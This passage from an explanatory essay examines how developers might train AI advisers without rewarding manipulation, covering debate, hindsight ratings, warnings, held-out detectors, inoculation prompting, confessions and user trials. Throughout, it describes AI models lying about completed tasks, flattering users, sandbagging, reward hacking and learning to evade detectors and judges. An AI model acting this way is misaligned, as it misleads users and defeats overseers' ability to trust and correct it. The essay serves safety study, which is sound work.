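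This success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, its criticisms grew much longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues capped criticisms at 150 words, which stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining subtler points. They think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also report that in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

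Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps an AI judge, using programming and logic problems and five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong answers the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of taking them on trust. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could train labelers to check claims in this way.

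Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If this holds for people, a developer could add one short criticism to each reply, which would take much less work than a full debate. Kenton and colleagues found, however, that an extra round during training made up for a weaker judge.

### When both debaters are more persuasive than the judge

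Davidson worries that the AIs on both sides of a debate may end up manipulating the judge. The verdict still depends on the merits if each debater's persuasiveness helps its side by the same amount, but equally skilled debaters may not benefit equally. Suppose the adviser needs only one sentence to make a reader feel that a duty is urgent, and the critic needs three paragraphs to explain why the feeling is misleading. Better writing on both sides could then widen the adviser's lead. It could equally favour the critic, if a better writer can state the objection in one sentence too.

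Some evidence suggests that wrong views can have the advantage in group discussion. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges opposing beliefs, let them read a debate and then had them discuss it in panels. On seven-judge panels made up of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their view 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed models, the pattern reversed: correct minorities gave up their view 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones corrected theirs 27.8% of the time. Carro and colleagues note that the mistaken judges may have held more firmly to the beliefs they were given. Still, the results give developers who use AI judges a reason not to fill a panel with copies of one model.

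Debate was also less reliable for AI judges than for people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

A critic trained to win also gets no reward for exposing a fault that the judge doesn't consider a fault. If a labeler sees no harm in leaving out the smaller yearly gift, a critic that points out the omission will lose, and it will learn to mention something else. The labeler's blind spot then affects the critic's training as well as the adviser's. The critic still narrows the gap, because labelers will accept many criticisms they would never have thought of. The gap is most likely to remain where labelers have mistaken views about what good advice looks like.

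An alternative is for AI advisers to cooperate instead of competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has them reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, and reports an average gain in judge accuracy of 12.9%. For the savings question, two advisers might agree that the answer depends on how likely the user is to lose her job and how much she should sacrifice for strangers. She or the labeler could look into the first.

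*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that most methods for breaking up a hard problem assume a person can judge each part clearly and correctly, although experts disagree about some parts. Breaking up the problem is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. That is probably true of the savings advice, because much of what makes the framed reply misleading concerns facts and options. But a labeler can't learn from a debate how much a person owes to strangers, and sufficiently persuasive debaters could lead her to either answer.

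### Rating the advice after its consequences

Labelers usually judge a reply before anyone has acted on it, so they reward the results they expect from it. Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed hindsight feedback, in which people rate advice after seeing its real or simulated consequences. They reported that models trained on simulated hindsight served users' goals better than models trained on immediate ratings.

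The booking assistant is a case where this should work, because a user who believes its lie will find out at the gate. The numbers below are invented, except that the ordering in the first column follows the earlier example.

| Reply after a booking error | Rating at once | Rating a month later | Rating after she also sees the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the booking succeeded | 9 | 2 | 1 |
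| Nudges her not to book | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Mentions the error | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Waiting a month removes the reward for lying, but the nudge now gets the highest rating because the user still doesn't know about the error. Honesty is rated highest only in the last column, where someone shows her what the assistant concealed. Waiting therefore helps expose manipulation that ends in a visible failure, but it helps much less when the harm is that the user missed an option.

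Even full disclosure afterwards may change little. In the book experiment, learning about the sponsorship barely reduced participants' wish to keep their book. Many of them may have liked it, and ratings of the outcome would have accurately shown that they were satisfied.

Deciding what counts as a consequence is even harder when the advice changes what a person values. Suppose the user gives away the $30,000 and says a year later that it was the best thing she ever did. Nobody could tell from her statement, any more than from a labeler's approval, whether the adviser had shown her a real duty or steered her into believing she had one.

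A developer could ask a labeler to judge the advice by the values she held before the conversation, but that would count every change of mind against the adviser, including those that came from good reasons. Asking what she would have come to value after plain advice seems closer to the right question, but nobody can observe that for one person. A trial that gave some users plain advice and compared the groups would reveal the influence, but it wouldn't settle which group had chosen better.

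Waiting to collect ratings may reduce the AI's influence on them. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on opinions had mostly faded months later. But by then the user's money is gone, and she may prefer to think she was right. The model that gave the advice will also probably be out of date by the time the developer can use the ratings. Simulating the consequences avoids the wait, but somebody has to decide which values the simulated user ends up with, which is what the developer needed the ratings to find out.

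### Warning the person who reads the advice

Two trials published in August 2026 tested whether telling people about an AI's influence helps them resist it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with the same chatbot, which was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and the third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions.

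Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people given no notice, 13.1 among those shown the AI label, and only 6.3 among those who had read the instructions. The label probably failed to reduce the effect because 98–99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. People who had read the instructions also argued back more and rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a 7-point scale.

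This is a large effect for such a simple measure, but it would be hard to repeat for an adviser that learned to manipulate from approval ratings. Such an adviser has no hidden instructions to disclose, so the developer could say only that training may have taught it to seek approval, which is vaguer and applies equally to its good advice. The trial also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the disclosure made people more discerning or just more suspicious. A labeler who became equally suspicious of everything would flag more manipulation but also more honest advice, and the penalty would work no better.

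A warning about a specific reply avoids some of this. AI Watchdog, a program by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, runs beside a chat window and uses a separate language model to check each reply for flattery, biased product recommendations and three other manipulative patterns. In the trial, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used these patterns at ten set points. They could flag any message they thought was manipulative. Some read a briefing on the patterns beforehand, with or without a writing exercise. Others got warnings during the chat, which some could dismiss and some had to answer in writing.

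| Help given | Manipulative messages flagged | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings they had to answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warnings reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. In one choice, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than its neighbour. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who received dismissible warnings. The briefings may have worked too, but the groups of 30 people were too small to establish this.

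None of the help significantly increased flagging, and 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. The results for flattery show that noticing manipulation can differ greatly from resisting it. Across the whole trial, people flagged flattery 4% of the time and followed the accompanying suggestion 77% of the time. They flagged the chatbot's claims to human feelings and memories more often, at 14%, but followed the accompanying suggestions almost as often, at 73%.

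Some people may not have flagged a message because they had just seen a warning about it and felt no need to report it, and because they had a trip to plan. Labelers paid to flag manipulation would do it more often, and the briefings, which came closest to labeler training, were associated with the highest rates of flagging. The warnings were also imperfect, since the experiment's script gave each person with dismissible warnings about four false alarms in 18 ordinary messages.

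The penalty depends on flags, so a warning that helps people resist manipulation may not improve training unless it also helps them notice it. If a warning leads the user to keep her $30,000, but she flags nothing and still gives the reply a thumbs-up, she is better off but the warning hasn't changed the adviser's training. Warnings could also affect training by making manipulative replies less popular. In the disclosure trial, people who had read the instructions felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. In the penalty formula, this would lower the approval that manipulation earns, even if the chance of a flag stayed the same.

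## Can detection be used without teaching the system to avoid it?

Developers can do this to some extent by keeping a detector out of training and using it only to decide whether the finished model is fit to release. Training then never rewards the model for getting past that detector, so a pass is better evidence of honesty than it would be if training had penalized the model when the detector caught it. That evidence weakens if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes. Other methods try to give the model better habits or reward it for admitting what it did wrong. Several have reduced sycophancy in small experiments, but researchers have mostly tested them on flattery, lying or cheating at tasks, and hardly at all on subtle steering.

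### Checking a finished model

Suppose a training method produces an honest adviser 20% of the time and a subtle manipulator 80% of the time. The held-out check passes every honest adviser and 10% of the manipulators. In 100 training runs, 20 honest advisers and 8 manipulators would pass, so a model that passes has a 29% chance of being a manipulator, compared with 80% without the check.

The same detector could achieve much less if used as a penalty in training. If training can turn each manipulative model that fails the detector into a similar one that passes, all 100 models will pass and 80 of them will still manipulate people. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this argument more generally about AI systems with unintended goals. It compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French.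 One asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first to succeed does speak French. The other puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, and the first person to see it looks up the translation.

The post concludes that training against such a detector is "doomed". A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that a penalty may also change how often training produces an honest model. Suppose the penalty makes the detector so much worse that it misses 90% of manipulators. In the example above, the penalty would still beat the held-out check if it raised the share of honest models from 20% to 70%. Such an increase is plausible, since Cundy and Gleave got mostly honest models when their probe caught more than 90% of lies. But a developer would need to know that the detector was that accurate before relying on it.

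The value of a held-out check also depends on its detection rate, which developers may not know. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different when a test catches 60% of problems than when it catches 99%. If the check in the example caught 60% of manipulators instead of 90%, a model that passed would have a 62% chance of being a manipulator.

One way to estimate the detection rate is to train models with a known fault and see how often auditors find it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) did this with biases planted in models that answer clinical questions. When auditors could study only a model's outputs, they succeeded more often with models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A detection rate measured on such models would therefore be too high for an adviser that steers people without writing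 down why.

The developer can also penalize what one detector flags and keep another out of training, but both may miss the same manipulation, as happened with the judges that Wong and colleagues held out of training. A held-out check is less likely to miss the same cases if it works differently, for example by measuring users' decisions instead of reading replies.

### When retries turn the check into a training signal

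If a model fails the check, the developer will probably train another. In the first example, retraining does no harm in itself. As long as each run independently has a 20% chance of producing an honest model, the model that eventually passes has a 29% chance of being a manipulator, however many attempts it took.

However, the developer doesn't know that the method works 20% of the time. It may never produce an honest model. Each run would then yield a manipulator with a 10% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten independent runs passes would be 65%, even though the check is just as accurate on each run.

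Failures should therefore make the developer doubt the method more. Suppose she starts out thinking the method is equally likely to yield an honest model 40% of the time or never. She still expects a 20% success rate on average, but now the number of attempts matters.

| Attempt | Chance that a method that never works has passed a manipulator by now | Chance that a model is a manipulator if it is the first to pass, on this attempt |
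|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 5 | 41% | 68% |
| 10 | 65% | 96% |

A pass that first comes on the tenth attempt is almost no evidence of success, because a method that sometimes worked would very likely have passed earlier. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes the same point without these numbers. Successive runs often differ only in a few settings, and even quite different methods may come from the same people and share their mistakes. The post recommends using a good detector on throwaway runs to find out which methods to abandon, rather than retrying until one model passes.

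Developers also usually look at what failed before retrying, change the training data or the reward, and keep the changes that improve the score on the held-out check. The check then slowly trains the system through the developers' choices, even though no software adds its score to the reward. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* accepts that developers can overfit to a check this way, but argues from experience with ordinary machine learning that the problem is much smaller than with direct training. A few dozen decisions by a developer carry far less information about a detector's blind spots than many thousands of scored replies.

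OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example of this. In September 2026 the company cancelled the model's release after internal tests found that it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Withholding the model is the intended use of a held-out check. But the next candidate will not be an independent draw, and if OpenAI adjusts its training until the deception scores improve, those scores will be weaker evidence than the first time.

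Retries are expensive too. With a 28% chance of passing, the developer in the example needs three or four runs on average, and *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* uses a hypothetical cost of $10 billion per run. A company that can afford only one or two runs may end up releasing a model that failed. The limit on attempts is most useful if the developer sets it before a nearly finished product makes one more try look reasonable.

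### Training good habits directly

A developer can also teach the model to give good advice instead of waiting for bad advice and punishing it. In the savings example, training might include many conversations in which the adviser describes every realistic option, says what is uncertain and leaves the decision to the user. The developer might also train the model to apply written principles, such as "mention the option the user would most regret not hearing about".

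OpenAI tried using reinforcement learning to train a model for good traits. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports that the researchers added a small amount of data to the model's ordinary training. The data consisted of realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, humility about what it knows, and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, honesty, sycophancy, reward hacking and health advice. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health. Later harmful fine-tuning eroded the good behaviour less than it did in an ordinary model.

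This is encouraging because the penalty argument depends on lessons about one tactic not carrying over to others, and here they carried over quite widely. But a model can score well on sycophancy benchmarks and still give harmful advice, as did the therapy model that Williams and colleagues trained with safety data. Graders also have to recognize the good trait to reward it. If they think the selectively framed reply is balanced, the model will learn selective framing as an example of balance.

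Anthropic relies more on written principles. The Decoder describes the "constitution" for its Claude models as the top-level guide to their training, meant to help them understand why they should behave in certain ways. Anthropic says this makes its models more resistant to attacks, which is separate from whether they steer the people they advise. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

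Disposition training would help most if later training is strongly regularized toward the starting model. Regularization protects only against replies the starting model rarely gives, and disposition training could make selective framing rare.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting leaves flawed training data or rewards in place and changes the instructions instead. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour during training, such as "tell the user what she wants to hear", and removes it afterwards. A model that already flatters people when told to has little left to learn from a flattering example, so training puts less pressure on it to flatter people by default.

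Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on sycophancy in *Inoculation Prompting*, using a small model, Gemma 2B. In the training examples, users proposed answers to a maths problem and were always right, so the model learned to agree with people as well as to solve the problem. Adding an instruction to these examples that told the model the user was correct made it less likely to confirm wrong answers later, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "behave" with "respond" removed much of the benefit. Instructions to praise the user reduced later praise but mostly did not reduce agreement.

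In another experiment, closer to persuasion, they trained a model on replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's minds, keeping only replies that were both persuasive and abusive. Most of the inoculation instructions reduced the abuse, and those that did also made the replies slightly more persuasive, according to a judge model. So the method can separate an unwanted style from persuasive skill. However, subtle steering is harder to recognize and name than abuse.

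That difference matters because the developer has to ask for the behaviour, and so has to know about it in advance, which Wichers and colleagues list among the method's limits. They also studied only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed examples, and in some cases longer training weakened the effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) examines traits that instructions barely bring out in the original model, so an inoculation prompt can do little about them. A tactic that nobody has yet described could be one of these traits, but an adviser's selective framing probably isn't, since the chatbots in the book experiment became subtler on request.

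The model may also still be capable of the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models inoculated against malicious behaviour showed it again when told "You are evil". *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes a related method that needs no instruction. The method adds an internal activation associated with sycophancy while the model trains on sycophantic examples, then removes that activation. This can leave the model less sycophantic than ordinary training would.

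*Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to models that learn from their own replies. The model replies to a prompt that tells it to behave well, and is then trained as though the prompt had permitted bad behaviour. In one test, where the reward favoured both quality and sycophancy, the method matched ordinary training on quality and produced less sycophancy. In another experiment, a general request to exploit the scoring worked better than a description of the specific exploit, which suggests that developers may not have to foresee every tactic.

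A third test used Cundy and Gleave's task with a probe that caught 70% of lies. The method reduced deception, but Azarbal and colleagues later found that random instructions did about as well. The original gain seems to have come from an accident in how they computed the updates, which kept the model closer to its starting point. The abstract of the published version, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, lists sycophancy, but not lying to users, among the behaviours the method prevents. The evidence that the method stops a model from evading a detector is therefore much weaker than it first appeared.

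In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check a user's answer to a simple sum, with evaluators that differed in how much they rewarded agreement. Each prompt included a label stating how suggestible the evaluator was, and none of the evaluators in training was close to incorruptible. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator could not be swayed at all. The model then wrongly approved the user's answer 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without the labels. The 21.6% average combines two very different outcomes, because three of the nine runs failed to improve.

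They also trained a model on politically slanted articles labeled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the training articles were unlabeled. The original model, which was not trained on the slanted articles, was even-handed 82.0% of the time. Labeling the articles prevented some of the loss in even-handedness, but leaving them out of training would have been better.

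For an adviser, the difficulty is writing an accurate label. A developer can say that a labeler has three minutes and can't see the booking log, but can't say that she overlooks a kind of framing nobody has noticed. The method also carries some risk because it deliberately teaches the model to behave differently for gullible and careful evaluators. If an adviser inferred from a conversation that its user was easily swayed, it might treat the user the way it had learned to treat gullible evaluators.

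### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model reports on its own behavior. The model first answers the user, then writes a separate report listing the instructions and goals the answer should have met, whether it met them, and any difficult judgements. A judge model scores the report only for honesty and completeness. Nothing in the report changes the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

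The judge that scores the confession can also make mistakes, so the model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, and the judge can verify a true admission more than half the time, admitting the violation earns more reward on average. The main task may not have an easy honest option. A model with a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests earns more reward on average by cheating.

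They tested this with a weak judge that scored both answers and confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the judge about its answers, and the judge caught fewer violations over time. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, until the model admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher.

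The tests covered scheming, reward hacking, violated instructions and made-up facts, but not manipulation of users. Training made one result worse, as the model more often failed to confess fully on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Barak and colleagues inspected these failures and found that most were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers without explaining why.

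An adviser that left out the smaller yearly gift could confess the omission in one sentence, and a judge could check the claim by rereading the reply. This would help a labeler as a critic's short objection would. But OpenAI found that confessions fail mainly when the model doesn't recognize that it did something wrong, and a model trained on approval may not treat a slanted answer as a violation. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer developers' questions honestly but never raise the ones they didn't think to ask. And if the judge considers the framed reply balanced, it will mark a true confession as inaccurate and reward denial more.

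Confessions reveal misbehaviour without reducing it, so the developer may be tempted to penalize what the model confesses. Suppose an honest confession earns 1 point, and she starts deducting 5 points from any answer that the model confesses was manipulative. The model now scores higher by denying the manipulation, so training can teach it to evade confession like any other detector. She can safely use confessions to warn users or to estimate how common a tactic is. Even rewriting the training data based on confessions carries some risk, because she will leave in place the tactics that the model doesn't confess.

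### Limiting how hard training pushes

All these methods work better when training has less opportunity to exploit the reward's remaining flaws. The simplest way to limit that opportunity is to stop training early. In the invented training run with a 10-point penalty, stopping after about eight rounds would have left the least manipulation, but the developer could not have worked out when to stop from the flags. She might have been able to with a held-out check, if she used it only a few times.

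Limiting how far training can change a model also limits useful learning. When Azarbal and colleagues kept their model closer to its starting point, regularization strong enough to prevent deception also held back the improvement in its reward. A developer can instead give approval less weight, which addresses the excessive agreeableness that OpenAI attributes to too strong a preference signal. This may be acceptable for an adviser, which could give better advice even if users liked it slightly less. Another possibility is feedback that removes the incentive to influence the evaluator. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies one candidate to sycophancy, the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method meant to reward honest answers when nobody can check them.

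### What AI companies say they do

OpenAI already tries to keep a model's step-by-step reasoning out of its training rewards, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions from the systems that monitor that reasoning. Its reinforcement learning guidelines, published on September 29, 2026, and summarized in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend that automated graders not see the reasoning. They also recommend live monitoring that catches as many misaligned actions as possible and can pause a training run.

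OpenAI has not always managed to keep graders from seeing its models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders saw it during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood, an outside research group, mostly agreed with the analysis.

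The September guidelines still recommend adjusting graders to penalize models that try to exploit their test environments. OpenAI thus protects the model's reasoning from training pressure but penalizes some of the bad behaviour it detects in the model's actions. The equivalent for an adviser would be to penalize manipulation that graders find in its replies and keep its reasoning as an independent check. That is sensible if the reasoning reveals the manipulation, but the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained nearly always described its harmful advice as good for the user.

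Monitoring became more prominent in OpenAI's statements that November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on November 30 OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry show they can reliably monitor a model before they build more powerful ones.

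Outside evaluators will also examine whether training rewarded the wrong things. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to OpenAI's internal models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess, among other claims, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Evaluators who can inspect the rewards could in principle find a penalty that favoured subtle steering, though their stated focus is on models that work against their developers, not on advice to users.

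In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* said the company would handle persuasion outside its main framework for severe risks, partly through its written rules for model behaviour and limits on political use. The later *Frontier Governance Framework* gives harmful manipulation a more formal place, listing it among the main risks that OpenAI assesses, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. Assessing the risk does not determine how OpenAI responds when a model is flagged for manipulation. A flag could block a release or lower the model's reward in training.

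### Comparing what people conclude

A developer can check for influence without asking anyone to recognize it. She randomly assigns similar users to different advisers, or to plain written information, and compares their decisions. If the groups' decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the choice of adviser changed some of them, even if every labeler approved of every reply. The book experiment measured influence this way.

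Unlike the chatbots in that experiment, an adviser trained on approval has no randomly chosen product to promote, so a difference between two advisers is harder to interpret. The second may have manipulated people, or it may have given them a good reason that the first left out. Still, when two advisers lead similar people to different conclusions about the same duty, the developer knows which conversations to read closely and can ask critics what each adviser omitted.

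Detecting small or targeted effects requires very large trials. The table shows roughly how many users each group needs for an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, if 30% of users give the money away after plain advice.

| Effect of the second adviser | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 15 more gifts per 100 users | 160 |
| 3 more gifts per 100 users | 3,800 |
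| 15 more per 100, but only among the 2% of users who are easily exploited | 370,000 |

The last row matters because the models that Williams and colleagues trained learned to target a group of that size. A company with millions of users could run such a trial, but an outside evaluator probably couldn't. A much smaller trial would be enough if the evaluator knew which users were vulnerable, though the relevant trait may be as arbitrary as liking red.

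Averages can also hide influence that pushes people in opposite directions. Suppose that, of 100 users who lean towards giving, 45 give after talking to a plain adviser and 60 after talking to a flattering one that encourages whatever they already want. Of 100 who lean against giving, 15 give after talking to the plain adviser and none after talking to the flattering one. Both advisers produce 60 gifts per 200 users, so comparing totals would show no difference. To detect this influence, the developer has to ask users for their views beforehand and compare the advisers' effects on users with similar views.

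Advisers trained on similar ratings may share a bias, and comparing them with one another will not reveal it. Adding a comparison group that reads plain information or consults a human expert helps, but someone has to write the information or choose the expert. It would be wrong to expose people to an adviser suspected of manipulation when $30,000 of their own money is at stake, but hypothetical choices may not match real ones.

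Trial results are also safest when kept out of the reward. If the developer penalized every measured change in users' decisions, the adviser could score well by leaving those decisions unchanged, even when it had information that should change them.
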